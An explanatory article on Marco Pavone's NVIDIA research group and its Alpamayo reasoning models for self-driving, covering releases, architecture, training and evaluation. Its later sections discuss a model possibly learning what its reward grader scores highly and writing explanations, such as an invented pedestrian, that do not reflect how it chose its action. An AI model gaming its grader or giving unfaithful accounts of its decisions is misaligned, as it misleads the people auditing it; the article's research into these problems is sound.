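# Marco Pavone's autonomous vehicle research at NVIDIA and the Alpamayo reasoning models for driving

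## What does Marco Pavone's research group at NVIDIA do?

Marco Pavone leads the NVIDIA research group behind Alpamayo, a family of AI models for self-driving cars. An Alpamayo model takes in video from a car's cameras, writes a short reason for what the car should do next, and outputs a path for the car to follow. NVIDIA published the first Alpamayo paper in October 2025 and has since released several versions of the model for anyone to download. Pavone is an Italian engineer who studies how cars, aerospace vehicles and robots can steer themselves. He is also a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University, where he founded and directs the Autonomous Systems Laboratory.

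Pavone studied at the University of Catania and received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2010. Before he joined Stanford, he was a research technologist in the robotics section of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Stanford University's profile *Marco Pavone*. He is now vice president of autonomous systems and physical AI research at NVIDIA, according to the company's biography *Marco Pavone* ("physical AI" is NVIDIA's term for AI that controls machines in the physical world). He was still a senior director at NVIDIA and an associate professor at Stanford in June 2025, when he gave the seminar *Ensuring Physical AI safety in AI-enabled autonomous systems* (2025) with Riccardo Mariani, NVIDIA's vice president for safety. Neither biography gives the year he joined NVIDIA.

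### The driving problem

Engineers grade self-driving cars on a scale that the Society of Automotive Engineers set out in 2014. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but a human must supervise it at all times. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set conditions, such as certain cities or routes, with no human needed. Most commercial robotaxis work at Level 4, according to NVIDIA's *What Is Autonomous Vehicle?*. NVIDIA's goal for Alpamayo is also Level 4.

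For a long time, developers built driving software as a chain of separate parts. A perception part finds the cars, people and lanes in the camera images, a prediction part estimates where the cars and people will go, and a planning part picks a path. This design lets engineers test each part separately, but each part passes on only a summary. A pedestrian becomes a box with a speed, and the summary may leave out that she is looking at her phone. In an explainer for NVIDIA, Pavone names this loss of information at each handoff as the main weakness of the modular design. End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one jointly trained network that maps sensor input to the car's motion.

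Developers usually train such a network by imitation learning. They adjust it until its trajectory (the car's planned positions and headings at fixed time steps) comes close to the one a human drove in a recording. This works well for situations that are common in the recordings. It works much less well in the long tail, the many kinds of driving situation that are each too rare for the training data to cover well, such as a mattress in the road. *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the first model, calls end-to-end systems brittle in these cases because examples are sparse and the network has little understanding of cause and effect. For example, the network learns that the driver braked but may not learn the reason.

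The group's remedy comes from language models, which give better answers on many tasks when they first write out intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can be used to try this in a car because it takes in images and text and outputs actions, here a driving path, often with text as well. In one example from the launch post on NVIDIA's developer site, the model receives video of a construction zone and writes "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones", along with a matching trajectory. In Alpamayo, this kind of text is called Chain of Causation (CoC), and it briefly states one driving decision and its observed causes.

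In his explainer, Pavone uses an analogy to argue that training on internet-scale data should help a model handle an obstacle such as a mattress. Someone who learns to drive at 18 already has 18 years of experience of the world, and the training data gives the model something similar. The argument is plausible, but it is only an analogy, and a model might identify a mattress correctly and still steer badly around it.

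Driving models are usually given open-loop tests, which compare their predicted trajectories with what a human driver did, without letting the model steer. The next camera image always comes from where the human drove, however bad the model's last prediction was, so the test cannot show how the model's errors would affect its later driving. In a closed-loop test, the model steers, and its errors change what it sees next. If it drifts toward the curb, for example, the next image shows the curb a little closer than it appears in most human driving. The model has less experience of such views, so its next error may be larger. The launch post, which Pavone signed, argues that open-loop tests are no longer enough for reasoning models. In NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, he wrote that training has the same weakness, because most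 developers train on recordings, while a car on the road has to deal with the results of its own choices.

### The group and its earlier work

Pavone's team was originally called NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Research Group* and covered perception, prediction, planning, control and the verification of safety-critical AI. It is now called the *Autonomous Systems and Physical AI Research (ASPIRE) Group*. The name seems to have changed in the second half of 2026, since NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an August fact sheet on Alpamayo, still used the old one. The group still works mainly on cars, but now also on trucks, off-road vehicles, drones, four-legged robots and humanoids.

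It divides its research into four areas:

- Foundation models for embodied autonomy. These are large models that connect language, perception and action, and they include the VLAs. The group also works on counterfactual reasoning (what would have happened had the car acted differently) and on models small enough to deploy.
- Agentic physical AI development. Here the group uses AI agents to speed up the engineering itself, from proposing hypotheses and labeling data to training and evaluation.
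- Simulation and reinforcement learning. The group rebuilds real drives as simulated scenes and trains models in them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a score for the results.
- Safety evaluation and assurance. This covers guardrails for the design, operation and validation of a system, such as monitors that watch a model while it runs and estimates of how uncertain it is.

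The group has already applied its simulation work to real-world testing. In the launch post, it describes Sim2Val, a method that adds simulated drives to real test data. The method cut the variance of some real-world measurements by up to 83%, so a developer needs fewer real miles to reach the same confidence in a result.

Several ideas in Alpamayo have precursors in the papers listed on Marco Pavone's NVIDIA research page. *DiffStack* joined prediction, planning and control so that one training signal could pass through all of them, which puts it about halfway between modular and end-to-end driving. *BITS* learned from recorded traffic to simulate other drivers, first choosing where a driver wants to go and then how they get there. Closed-loop tests need simulated traffic of this sort. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* proposed scoring a prediction error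 by how much it would matter to the car's plan, an early sign of the group's unhappiness with tests that only measure distance from a recording.

### The releases

The public record of Alpamayo covers a little over a year:

- October 30, 2025: Wang and colleagues post their paper on Alpamayo-R1, the first model.
- December 2025: around the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, NVIDIA puts the model on the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, for non-commercial use. AlpaSim comes out too. It is NVIDIA's open simulator for closed-loop tests, built from reconstructed real drives.
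- January 5, 2026: at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, NVIDIA launches Alpamayo as a family of models, data and tools, and renames the first model Alpamayo 1. (The company has since started to call it Alpamayo 1 Nano.)
- March 16, 2026: Pavone announces Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026). It accepts navigation commands such as "turn left in 200m" and works with varying numbers of cameras.
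- May 31, 2026: NVIDIA announces Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger model with a view all around the car, and AlpaGym, a framework for reinforcement learning inside AlpaSim. The AlpaGym code follows over the summer.
- Summer 2026: the group releases the CoC Autolabeler, which writes Chain of Causation labels for driving clips without human annotators. Pavone had promised it in March.
- August 4, 2026: NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super itself, with 34 billion parameters against 10 billion for the two earlier models.
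- November 10, 2026: Pavone and his colleague Boris Ivanovic present Alpamayo 2 Edge, with 2 billion parameters, in NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026).
- December 3, 2026: NVIDIA releases a version of Alpamayo 2 Edge for robots.

Until November, the Alpamayo models were meant for the data center. At CES, NVIDIA described them as teacher models, which developers would fine-tune and then distill by training a smaller model to copy the large one. The smaller model would go in the car. Alpamayo 2 Edge is the first Alpamayo model that NVIDIA designed to run on the car's own computer.

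By August 2026, users had downloaded the models more than 600,000 times. This indicates interest, but according to the August fact sheet, Pavone has warned against treating downloads or experiments as confirmed production use. At that time, NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027.

### From cars to other robots

The robot model released in December is the clearest product so far of the group's wider remit. It takes camera images and an instruction in plain language, and outputs waypoints, each a position on the ground plus a heading. A separate controller then moves the legs or wheels, so one model can work on very different robots. NVIDIA tested it on standard navigation tasks in which a robot must follow written directions through a building or find a certain kind of object. It had the highest success rate of the models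 compared, although it was the smallest.

The model still needs some retraining to work with a new robot body. For humanoids, NVIDIA provides a recipe for fine-tuning it on demonstrations with the Unitree G1 robot in digital scans of real buildings. After fine-tuning, the model reached its goal more often in closed-loop simulation.

For off-road driving, NVIDIA starts with the car version of Alpamayo 2 Edge. The model navigated a simulated quarry with no extra training, and its trajectories on mining terrain became more accurate after fine-tuning on just 60 scenarios. Specializing in dirt tracks can make a model worse on ordinary roads, so NVIDIA uses a mixture of experts that keeps the original network, adds an off-road specialist, and trains a router to combine the two. This cut the off-road trajectory error by 13.0% and recovered 5.6% of the accuracy on normal roads. The humanoid and quarry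 results come from simulators, so they don't yet show that a robot can do the same in a real building or mine. NVIDIA calls navigation a first step toward one reasoning-based system for every robot.

### What is open and what is not

Anyone who accepts the terms can download the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. NVIDIA first released the models for research and development only. In August 2026 it put all the models then in the family under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive license from the Linux Foundation that allows commercial use. The source code is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. One of the tools, NVIDIA's *AlpaGym*, is in early development and supports only Alpamayo 1.5, according to its project page.

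NVIDIA keeps most of the training data private.

| | Hours of driving | Reasoning labels |
|---|---|---|
| Private, for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 | 80,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Private, for Alpamayo 2 Super | about 115,000 | about 3,700,000 |
| Public dataset | about 1,700 | 2,077 |

The public dataset is about 2% of the size of the one used to train Alpamayo 1. It is still large by research standards, and it has clips from 25 countries and reasoning labels that humans have verified. The dataset's license is much more restrictive than the models' license. It limits use to internal development with NVIDIA technology, forbids redistribution, and expires 12 months after the first download.

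An outside laboratory can run the models, retrain them on its own recordings and test them in AlpaSim. But it cannot repeat the original training, and it has no good way to check whether a test scene resembles something the model trained on. Alpamayo 1 has a full research paper, but as of August 2026 NVIDIA had published only model cards (short technical data sheets) and blog posts for Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 Super.

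### What belongs to Pavone himself

The Alpamayo paper has 42 named authors, with Yan Wang and Wenjie Luo first, Ivanovic second to last and Pavone last. Engineering papers usually list the head of the group last, so Pavone probably directed the work, but the author order doesn't show whether he designed any particular part of it. The December robot release lists five other people and does not include him.

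Pavone's title covers research, and NVIDIA sells its full self-driving system under a separate brand, DRIVE. 9colonne's *An Italian engineer is teaching cars to drive themselves* described his role too broadly when it reported that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, had entrusted the development of self-driving cars to him.

Pavone named Alpamayo after a 5,947-meter peak in the Peruvian Andes. He told the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that he chose the name because he is fond of the mountain, though the Matterhorn would also have done.

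Pavone is also responsible for the arguments in the work he has signed, including four posts about Alpamayo on NVIDIA's developer site. He states his view most compactly in the abstract of a summer-school lecture, *Reasoning Models for Physical AI*. He contends there that traditional chains of perception and planning struggle with rare and dangerous situations, and that models which combine reasoning with action can handle them better. He also counts safety and real-world deployment among the open challenges.

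## How does Alpamayo turn camera images into a driving plan?

Alpamayo 1 has two networks. The larger one, the backbone, is a vision-language model that reads the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes the Chain of Causation. The smaller one, the action expert, then computes how the car should accelerate and steer over the next 6.4 seconds.

### From images to a written reason

The released model takes images from four cameras: one with a wide front view, one with a telephoto front view, and one facing each side. It uses the latest four frames from each camera, taken a tenth of a second apart, for 16 images in total. It also receives the car's position and heading at 16 moments over the past 1.6 seconds, and a fixed prompt to give its reasoning and then the trajectory. Jeon, Lee and colleagues worked out these details from the released code for their 2026 paper, *Latency Analysis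 and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*.

The backbone processes all its input as tokens, the small units that language models use to process text. Wang and colleagues divide each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An image of 448 by 280 pixels has 32 by 20 patches, and halving that grid in both directions leaves 16 by 10, or 160 tokens, so 16 images take 2,560 tokens. The car's past motion also becomes tokens, from an extra vocabulary that represents numbers.

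More tokens require more computing, and self-driving cars often have six to ten cameras, so the model also supports two encoders that produce fewer tokens. One, which Pavone co-developed, merges all the camera images into a 3D representation of fixed size. In the paper's example, it uses 288 tokens for each moment, however many cameras the car has. The other, Flex, compresses images across both cameras and time, up to 20-fold. Wang and colleagues kept the simple method as the default because it suits a few cameras and a short history. In their list of contributions, they credit Pavone with conceiving and guiding the project, and others with building the decoder, the labels and the training system.

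The model described in the paper is built on Cosmos-Reason, which NVIDIA trained on 3.7 million questions about images and video to give it some physical common sense. The Alpamayo team added 100,000 driving examples labeled with the important objects and an explanation of the next action. The released model may use a different version of Cosmos-Reason, since Jeon and colleagues found that its code builds on the open model Qwen3-VL, while the first Cosmos-Reason was built on the older Qwen2.5-VL.

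The backbone reads all its input at once and then writes the CoC one token at a time. As it does so, each of its 36 layers stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. This cache is the only link between the backbone and the action expert. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each layer of the action expert reads the cache of the matching backbone layer. The action expert therefore receives the backbone's internal record of the images, the motion and the written reason together, rather than a plain command such as "stop", and it could in principle base its plan mostly on the images.

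### From 64 pairs of numbers to a path

The action expert outputs 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. The first number in each pair is the acceleration *a*, and the second is the curvature *κ*, which is one divided by the radius of the bend. Wang and colleagues first tried to predict positions directly, but sensor noise in the recorded positions made training harder. They now calculate the accelerations and curvatures from each recorded drive with a fitting method that smooths out the noise.

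To turn the pairs into a path, the model treats the car as a unicycle, a single wheel that can roll and turn but cannot slide sideways. Let *v* be the speed, *θ* the heading, *x* and *y* the position, and Δt the time step of 0.1 seconds. A prime marks the value one step later:

- v′ = v + a·Δt
- θ′ = θ + κ·(v·Δt + ½·a·Δt²)
- x′ = x + ½·Δt·(v·cos θ + v′·cos θ′)
- y′ = y + ½·Δt·(v·sin θ + v′·sin θ′)

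Suppose the car is traveling at 10 m/s and the first pair is an acceleration of −2 m/s² and a curvature of 0.01 per meter, which is a bend with a radius of 100 meters. The new speed is 10 − 2 × 0.1 = 9.8 m/s. The expression in brackets in the second line is the distance covered, 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 meters, and multiplying it by the curvature gives a turn of 0.0099 radians, a little over half a degree. If the car started at the origin with a heading of zero, it is now about 0.99 meters forward and 5 millimeters to the side, and the next pair is applied from there.

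Because each step builds on the last, small errors add up. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² over the full 6.4 seconds moves the end of the path by about 2 meters. The unicycle equations prevent sideways jumps, but they don't account for other cars or the edge of the road, so the networks have to learn to do that.

### How the action expert chooses the numbers

There is often more than one good plan. For example, a driver behind a double-parked van can wait or pull around it. A network trained to output a single best guess may average the two plans and head for the corner of the van. The action expert uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into one definite plan.

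In training, the program takes the human driver's sequence of actions *a* (now all 64 pairs together) and a random sequence of the same size, the noise. It picks a number *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

- a_t = t·a + (1 − t)·noise

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is what the human did. The straight line from one to the other always has the same direction, which is the target the network learns to predict:

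- target = a − noise

The network takes the mixture, the value of *t* and the backbone's cache as input. Its training loss is the distance between its prediction and the target.

When the model drives, there is no human sequence to aim for. The action expert starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction, moves a tenth of the way along it, and repeats this ten times:

- next a_t = a_t + 0.1·(predicted direction)

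For example, if the noise for a single acceleration value is +1 and the right answer is −2, the ideal direction is −3, so each step subtracts 0.3 and the value reaches −2 after ten steps. Real predictions are less exact because the mixture is mostly noise early on and many plans are still possible. They become more specific as the noise fades.

Different noise can lead to different plans, so a developer can ask for several trajectories at once. Alpamayo 1 writes a separate reason for each. Jeon and colleagues tried using one shared reason for all of them and found that the trajectories varied almost as much as with separate reasons.

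### Why the model learns actions in two forms

The backbone also learns to write actions itself, as discrete tokens. The team divides the range of possible accelerations and curvatures into equal bins and gives each bin a token, so a trajectory of 64 acceleration-curvature pairs becomes 128 tokens. The car never uses these tokens, but Wang and colleagues say training on them has several benefits. Reasoning and actions share one vocabulary, so the backbone can learn both by predicting the next token, and it also learns how cars move. Reinforcement learning becomes easier too, because the backbone assigns every token a probability that training can raise or lower directly.

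Discrete tokens are a poor fit for driving because the backbone would have to generate all 128 in sequence, while the action expert refines the whole trajectory at once. The continuous decoder's trajectories were also smoother. 97% had comfortable acceleration, compared with 44% for a token-based model of the same size, though that model used a more compressed set of tokens.

The action expert learns from the backbone's cache, but the team blocks its training signal from flowing back, so the expert's errors cannot change what the backbone has learned. The drawback is that any improvement in the backbone's choice of action can affect the driving only through the cache, because, according to the paper, reinforcement learning works through the discrete tokens while the car follows the continuous decoder.

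### How the team makes Chain of Causation data

Other groups had published driving data with written explanations, but Wang and colleagues found three common faults in those explanations. Some did not name a driving decision. Some listed facts that were irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather. Others cited events that happened after the decision, because the annotator had watched the whole video.

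One older label describes a person pushing a trolley toward the car on the left side of the road and ends with "Please be cautious." A model can't learn from this whether to brake, steer or carry on. A CoC label for a different scene describes the car as "decelerating and waiting at the stop sign, as it is an all-way stop". It then mentions a black SUV coming from the left and a white car from the right, with the car expected to go once it has yielded to them.

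To create the second kind of label, the team starts with a fixed list of 15 driving decisions. Each label can include at most one decision from each column.

| Speed | Steering |
|---|---|
| Hold or reach a target speed | Keep to the lane |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | Merge or split between roads |
| Adapt to the road, such as a curve or speed bump | Move over within the lane |
| Adjust speed to find a gap | Briefly cross the lane line to pass a hazard |
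| Speed up to overtake | Change lanes |
| Yield to someone with priority | Pull over |
| Stop at a line, light or sign | Turn |
| | Abort a steering maneuver |

The list of possible causes is open-ended and includes other road users, traffic lights, lane markings, the route and the weather. A label may include only what directly influenced the decision, and it should give the nearest cause. For a car third in line at a red light, the nearest cause is the stopped car in front, not the light.

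To label a 20-second clip, the team picks a keyframe, usually 0.5 seconds before the car starts to react. The model sees the 2 seconds before the keyframe and has to predict the 6 seconds after it, so every cause in the label must be visible in those 2 seconds. If a driver brakes less than half a second after a traffic light changes, the usual keyframe would come before the change, so the team moves it to the moment the light changes. For slower decisions, such as waiting for a gap before a lane change, the team marks a period and takes keyframes from within it.

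Human annotators first mark the possible causes using only the 2 seconds of history. They then see the rest of the clip and discard it if the driving was illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, they choose the first decision after the keyframe and write the label using the causes they marked, plus the route or traffic rules where these apply. A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors check 10–20% of them again.

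This is slow, and the team aims to have humans verify only about 10% of the data. For the rest, the team uses simple rules to find the moments when the car's motion changes, for example from holding its speed to braking. A large model such as GPT-5 then receives the video, the car's path and its motions, and writes the label. The model is instructed to take causes from the first 2 seconds and to use the later 6 only to identify the driver's decision. The dataset in the paper has 700,000 labeled segments.

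The team also used GPT-5 to grade the labels, using true-or-false questions about 2,000 examples. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 might favor labels written by a model like itself, but its grades matched human graders' 92% of the time, so that bias is probably not the main reason for the large gap.

A harder problem is that outsiders infer the reason in each label without asking the driver. A driver who seems to slow for a pedestrian may have been looking for a parking space. A model can learn from the labels to give plausible causes for what drivers do, but the labels are weaker evidence of the drivers' actual reasons.

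### The three training stages

In the first stage, the team trains the backbone on ordinary driving recordings to predict the 128 action tokens, and trains the action expert with flow matching.

The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on the CoC data. Training maximizes the probability the model gives to the labeled reason and the human driver's actions, given the images and past motion. Wang and colleagues explain that imitation isn't enough because the model can copy mistakes in the automatic labels, memorize common phrases, or name a cause that isn't in the scene. Nothing forces the trajectory to match the text either. For example, the model may write that the car stops at a sign and then accelerates, but produce a trajectory that stops halfway and never restarts.

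The third stage is reinforcement learning, which grades what the model itself produces. The team uses a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For one scene, the model generates a group of samples, each with a reason and a trajectory, and each sample gets a reward *r*. Its advantage is that reward minus the group's mean:

- A_i = r_i − mean(r)

If four samples earn 1, 3, 4 and 4, the mean is 3 and the advantages are −2, 0, 1 and 1. In the paper's version, training then raises the probability of each sample with a weight proportional to exp(β·A_i), where β sets how strongly training favors the best samples. With β = 1, the two best samples get about 41% of the weight each, the middle one 15% and the worst 2%. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its state after fine-tuning.

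The total reward has three parts:

- **Reasoning quality.** A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Cosmos-Reason, compares the written reason with the label and gives it 0 to 5 points. Full marks require both the behavior and the causes to match. The team's argument for using such a judge is that checking a driving explanation is easier than writing one. But the judge sees camera images from only one moment, so it depends on the label for anything that involves motion.
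- **Agreement of reasoning with action.** A program translates the trajectory into simple motions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behavior from the text. If they match in both speed and steering, the reward is 1. If they don't, or if the program can't find a decision in the text, it is 0.
- **Trajectory quality.** This part penalizes distance from the human's path, collisions and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration).

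The agreement reward does not depend on the stated cause. If the model writes that it is braking for a pedestrian who isn't there, and the trajectory brakes, the output still gets the full point. Only the reasoning reward, which compares the text with the label, can detect the invented pedestrian. Neither reward tests whether the written reason produced the action.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate many samples and a second model has to grade them. The team therefore selects scenes where the model's most probable samples are not the ones that earn the highest rewards, and mixes in a similar number of random scenes. Wang and colleagues tested this training stage on a small 0.5-billion-parameter model.

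The downloadable version of Alpamayo 1 did not go through this third stage, so outside tests of the unmodified model measure only the results of the first two. It also lacks the route input that the team tried in its experiments, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the guide that accompanies the code. Alpamayo 1.5 was the first release with reinforcement learning, and it has a newer backbone with 8.2 billion parameters and an action expert with 2.3 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026).

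### What Alpamayo 2 Super changed

Alpamayo 2 Super keeps the basic design but enlarges the backbone, which interprets the scene and writes about it. The new backbone, Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner, has 32 billion of the model's 34 billion parameters. The action expert still has 2.3 billion and plans 64 steps over 6.4 seconds, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). Up to seven cameras give the model an all-round view, which helps with lane changes and merges. The model was also trained with reinforcement learning.

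The larger change is in what the model can produce. Besides a trajectory and a CoC, developers can ask it for:

- a meta-action, which is a short statement of intent such as "yield" or "change lanes". A separate planner can use it, or a developer can check it against the trajectory.
- answers to questions about the scene, with boxes drawn around the objects they mention. A reviewer can then see which pedestrian the model means.
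- CoC labels for new recordings, so the model can take over some of the work that the first team gave to GPT-5.

NVIDIA tested the labeling on 8,000 of its own clips, using a judge model to compare the results with expert labels. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.652 for similarity, against 0.450 for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 32B. NVIDIA reports the same two scores for question answering, so one of the pairs may be a copying error.

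The model normally uses the car's real future path to label a clip, as GPT-5 did. If a recording has no future path, the model can predict one and explain the predicted path as though the car had driven it. These labels are easy to produce, but they contain no information about what a human driver would have done. A smaller model trained on them learns to copy Alpamayo's behavior, including its mistakes.

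## Does the written reasoning improve the driving, and does it explain it?

Written reasoning is functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), including Pavone, draw this distinction in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* Reasoning can have either property without the other. Writing a sentence about a cyclist might help the model plan a better path even if something else in the image determined the maneuver. The model might also accurately state its reasons for a bad plan.

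### Driving with and without reasoning

NVIDIA's main open-loop score is minADE6. The model predicts six trajectories for a recorded scene, and the evaluator computes the average displacement error (ADE) of each one, which is its mean distance from the human driver's path:

- ADE = (1/T)·Σ‖p_t − h_t‖
- minADE6 = the lowest ADE of the six predictions

Here p_t is the predicted position at step t, h_t is the human's position at the same step, and T is the number of steps. If the human went straight, five predictions turn left, and the sixth goes straight with an average gap of 0.8 meters, the score is 0.8 meters. This scoring method avoids penalizing a model for considering other sensible plans, but a car has to choose one trajectory without knowing what the human did. When Wang and colleagues scored only the most likely trajectory of a small fine-tuned model, the average error was 2.12 meters.

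To measure the effect of reasoning, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a base model on the same data. One learned to output only a trajectory, another to describe the maneuver briefly before the trajectory, and the third to write the full Chain of Causation before the trajectory. The table gives minADE6 over 6 seconds, in meters.

| Test | Trajectory only | Maneuver first | Full CoC first |
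|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, 0.5 billion parameters, route given | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |
| Ordinary cases, 0.5 billion, route given | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Ordinary cases, 0.5 billion, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary cases, 3 billion, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |

The copy with full reasoning had the lowest error in every row. When the model knew the route, full reasoning reduced the error by about 13 centimeters on hard cases and 4 centimeters on ordinary ones. Describing the maneuver without its causes accounted for about half of the reduction on hard cases. Naming the causes seems to help as well, but a model that writes more text also does more computation before it plans, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

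The same team ran a closed-loop test in 75 AlpaSim scenes of 20 seconds each, chosen for dense interactions with other traffic. The car left the road in 11±2% of scenes with reasoning and 17±3% without it, or about 8 scenes instead of 13. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4±3% to 3±2%, or from three scenes to about two, which could easily be chance. The AlpaSim score, the average distance in kilometers between such events, rose from 0.38±0.04 to 0.50±0.08. A version of the score excluding rear-end encounters, where the model is not at fault, barely changed (0.86±0.11 to 0.87±0.18).

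The simulation also had limits that affect both models. The other cars followed their recorded paths and could not react to the model's driving. The team excluded events more than 4 meters from the recorded drive because simulated images become less reliable there, but this may have hidden some of the worst mistakes.

All these figures come from the October 2025 version of the paper, whose abstract reports a 35% reduction in off-road events and a 25% reduction in close encounters. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' January 2026 revision instead reports a 35% reduction in close encounters and omits the off-road result, with no explanation of the change. NVIDIA's catalogue page for Alpamayo 1.5 still lists the October figures, followed by a leftover internal reminder to update them for the 10-billion-parameter model.

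Reasoning also takes time. In the paper's speed test, writing 40 tokens of text took 70 of the 99 milliseconds, and a model without reasoning needed 29. Other design choices made a larger difference in simulation. In a separate experiment, generating trajectories with flow matching instead of token by token raised the at-fault AlpaSim score from 0.59±0.17 to 1.27±0.34 and made the model slightly faster.

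### The released models

The released Alpamayo 1 has an AlpaSim score of 0.73±0.01 on 910 scenes and an open-loop minADE6 of 1.22 meters on 937 hard samples, according to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo R1 10B*. In August 2026, NVIDIA reported AlpaSim scores of 1.37±0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 1.50±0.13 for Alpamayo 2 Super, on 913 scenes. Their minADE6 scores were almost identical, at 0.916 and 0.911 meters, but they were measured on a new set of 1,434 samples, so they are not comparable with Alpamayo 1's.

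Alpamayo 1.5 drove almost twice as far between events as Alpamayo 1, but it also had a newer backbone and was trained with reinforcement learning, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning by itself.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who both work at NVIDIA, tested the released Alpamayo 1 with and without its reasoning on 1,996 recorded scenes. When they removed the reasoning by limiting the model's text to a single token, the average error rose from 2.01 to 2.31 meters. They repeated the comparison with noise, fog, darkness and glare added to the images, and reasoning reduced the error under every condition, by 11.8% on average. It helped most with lane changes, where it cut the error by 0.91 meters, and least with simple lane keeping.

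This is consistent with the idea that reasoning matters most when there is a decision to make. But Alpamayo 1 was trained to plan after writing a reason, so cutting the reason off puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which may cause some of the extra error. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that a stronger test would replace the reasoning with dummy text of the same length. The comparison by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because each copy was trained on the format it was tested in, but the models were much smaller.

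### A small model without reasoning

In November 2026, a model with no written reasoning beat both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. It has 68 million parameters, less than 1% of the number in either Alpamayo model. The research lab KE:SAI built it and trained it in under a day on a single computer with eight H100 chips. The training used roughly 1,800 hours of public driving data, about 2% of what NVIDIA used for Alpamayo 1.

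KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) attributes much of the result to a training order that prevents shortcuts. Recorded cars mostly hold their speed, so a network given the current speed can do well in training by predicting that it won't change, but then brake too late when the car ahead slows. KE:SAI's model therefore learns to recognize the road and the objects on it before it receives the speed and learns to plan. In the last stage it also receives points along the intended route, but 75% of the training samples omit them so that the model can't simply steer toward them.

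The result shows that a model can do well in AlpaSim without written reasoning, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell how Alpamayo would drive without its reasoning. KE:SAI's model uses only a front camera and can receive exact points on the route, while the released Alpamayo 1 uses four cameras and receives no route. KE:SAI's model was also trained on about seven hours of data from AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have helped it in that simulator. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, as Wang and colleagues did, but at full size, and test them in more than 75 scenes.

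### Rewarding better explanations

NVIDIA says the written reasoning makes driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". An auditor needs the text to describe the scene correctly and to be related to the trajectory, so better driving alone is not enough to support this claim.

The reinforcement learning experiments by Wang and colleagues show that a model can improve in one respect while getting worse in the other. The experiments started from the small fine-tuned model and added one reward at a time. The reasoning grade is out of 5, and the agreement score is out of 1.

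| Rewards | ADE (m) | Reasoning grade | Agreement with action | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning, consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency, safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the model wrote much better explanations, but its trajectories matched them less often. Adding the consistency reward brought agreement between explanations and trajectories to 0.85 and reduced trajectory error by 9%. The largest drop in close encounters came with the safety reward, which applies to the trajectory, not the text.

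The grade and the agreement score measure the same things that training rewarded. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what the grader scores highly, and an independent judge might find a smaller gain.

### Why agreement is not enough

Text and action can agree without either depending on the other. If the image shows a red light, the backbone may write "stop" while the action expert plans a stop directly from the image. Foutter and colleagues therefore consider agreement necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Under their strict definition, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text must produce a right turn, and the image must affect the action only through the text.

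Alpamayo cannot meet this definition because its action expert also draws on the images. It would also be odd to demand this, since a sentence such as "nudge left" leaves out the exact distance to the curb, which the car needs to steer. It is more realistic to hope that the text influences the action and names the causes that mattered most.

To see whether better driving comes with better reasoning, Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two written reasons differed in substance and whether each one fit the scene. The researchers then checked which version had the lower trajectory error. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the newer reasoning was better, but the trajectory also often improved when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers call the connection inconclusive,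 which seems right for 200 samples split into several small groups. Training can also improve the planning without changing the text, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores its text.

Their remedy is Pinocchio, a critic model that checks five links in a structured explanation:

- The scene description fits the image.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The chosen maneuver follows from the justification.
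- The trajectory carries out the maneuver.
- The trajectory also fits the justification.

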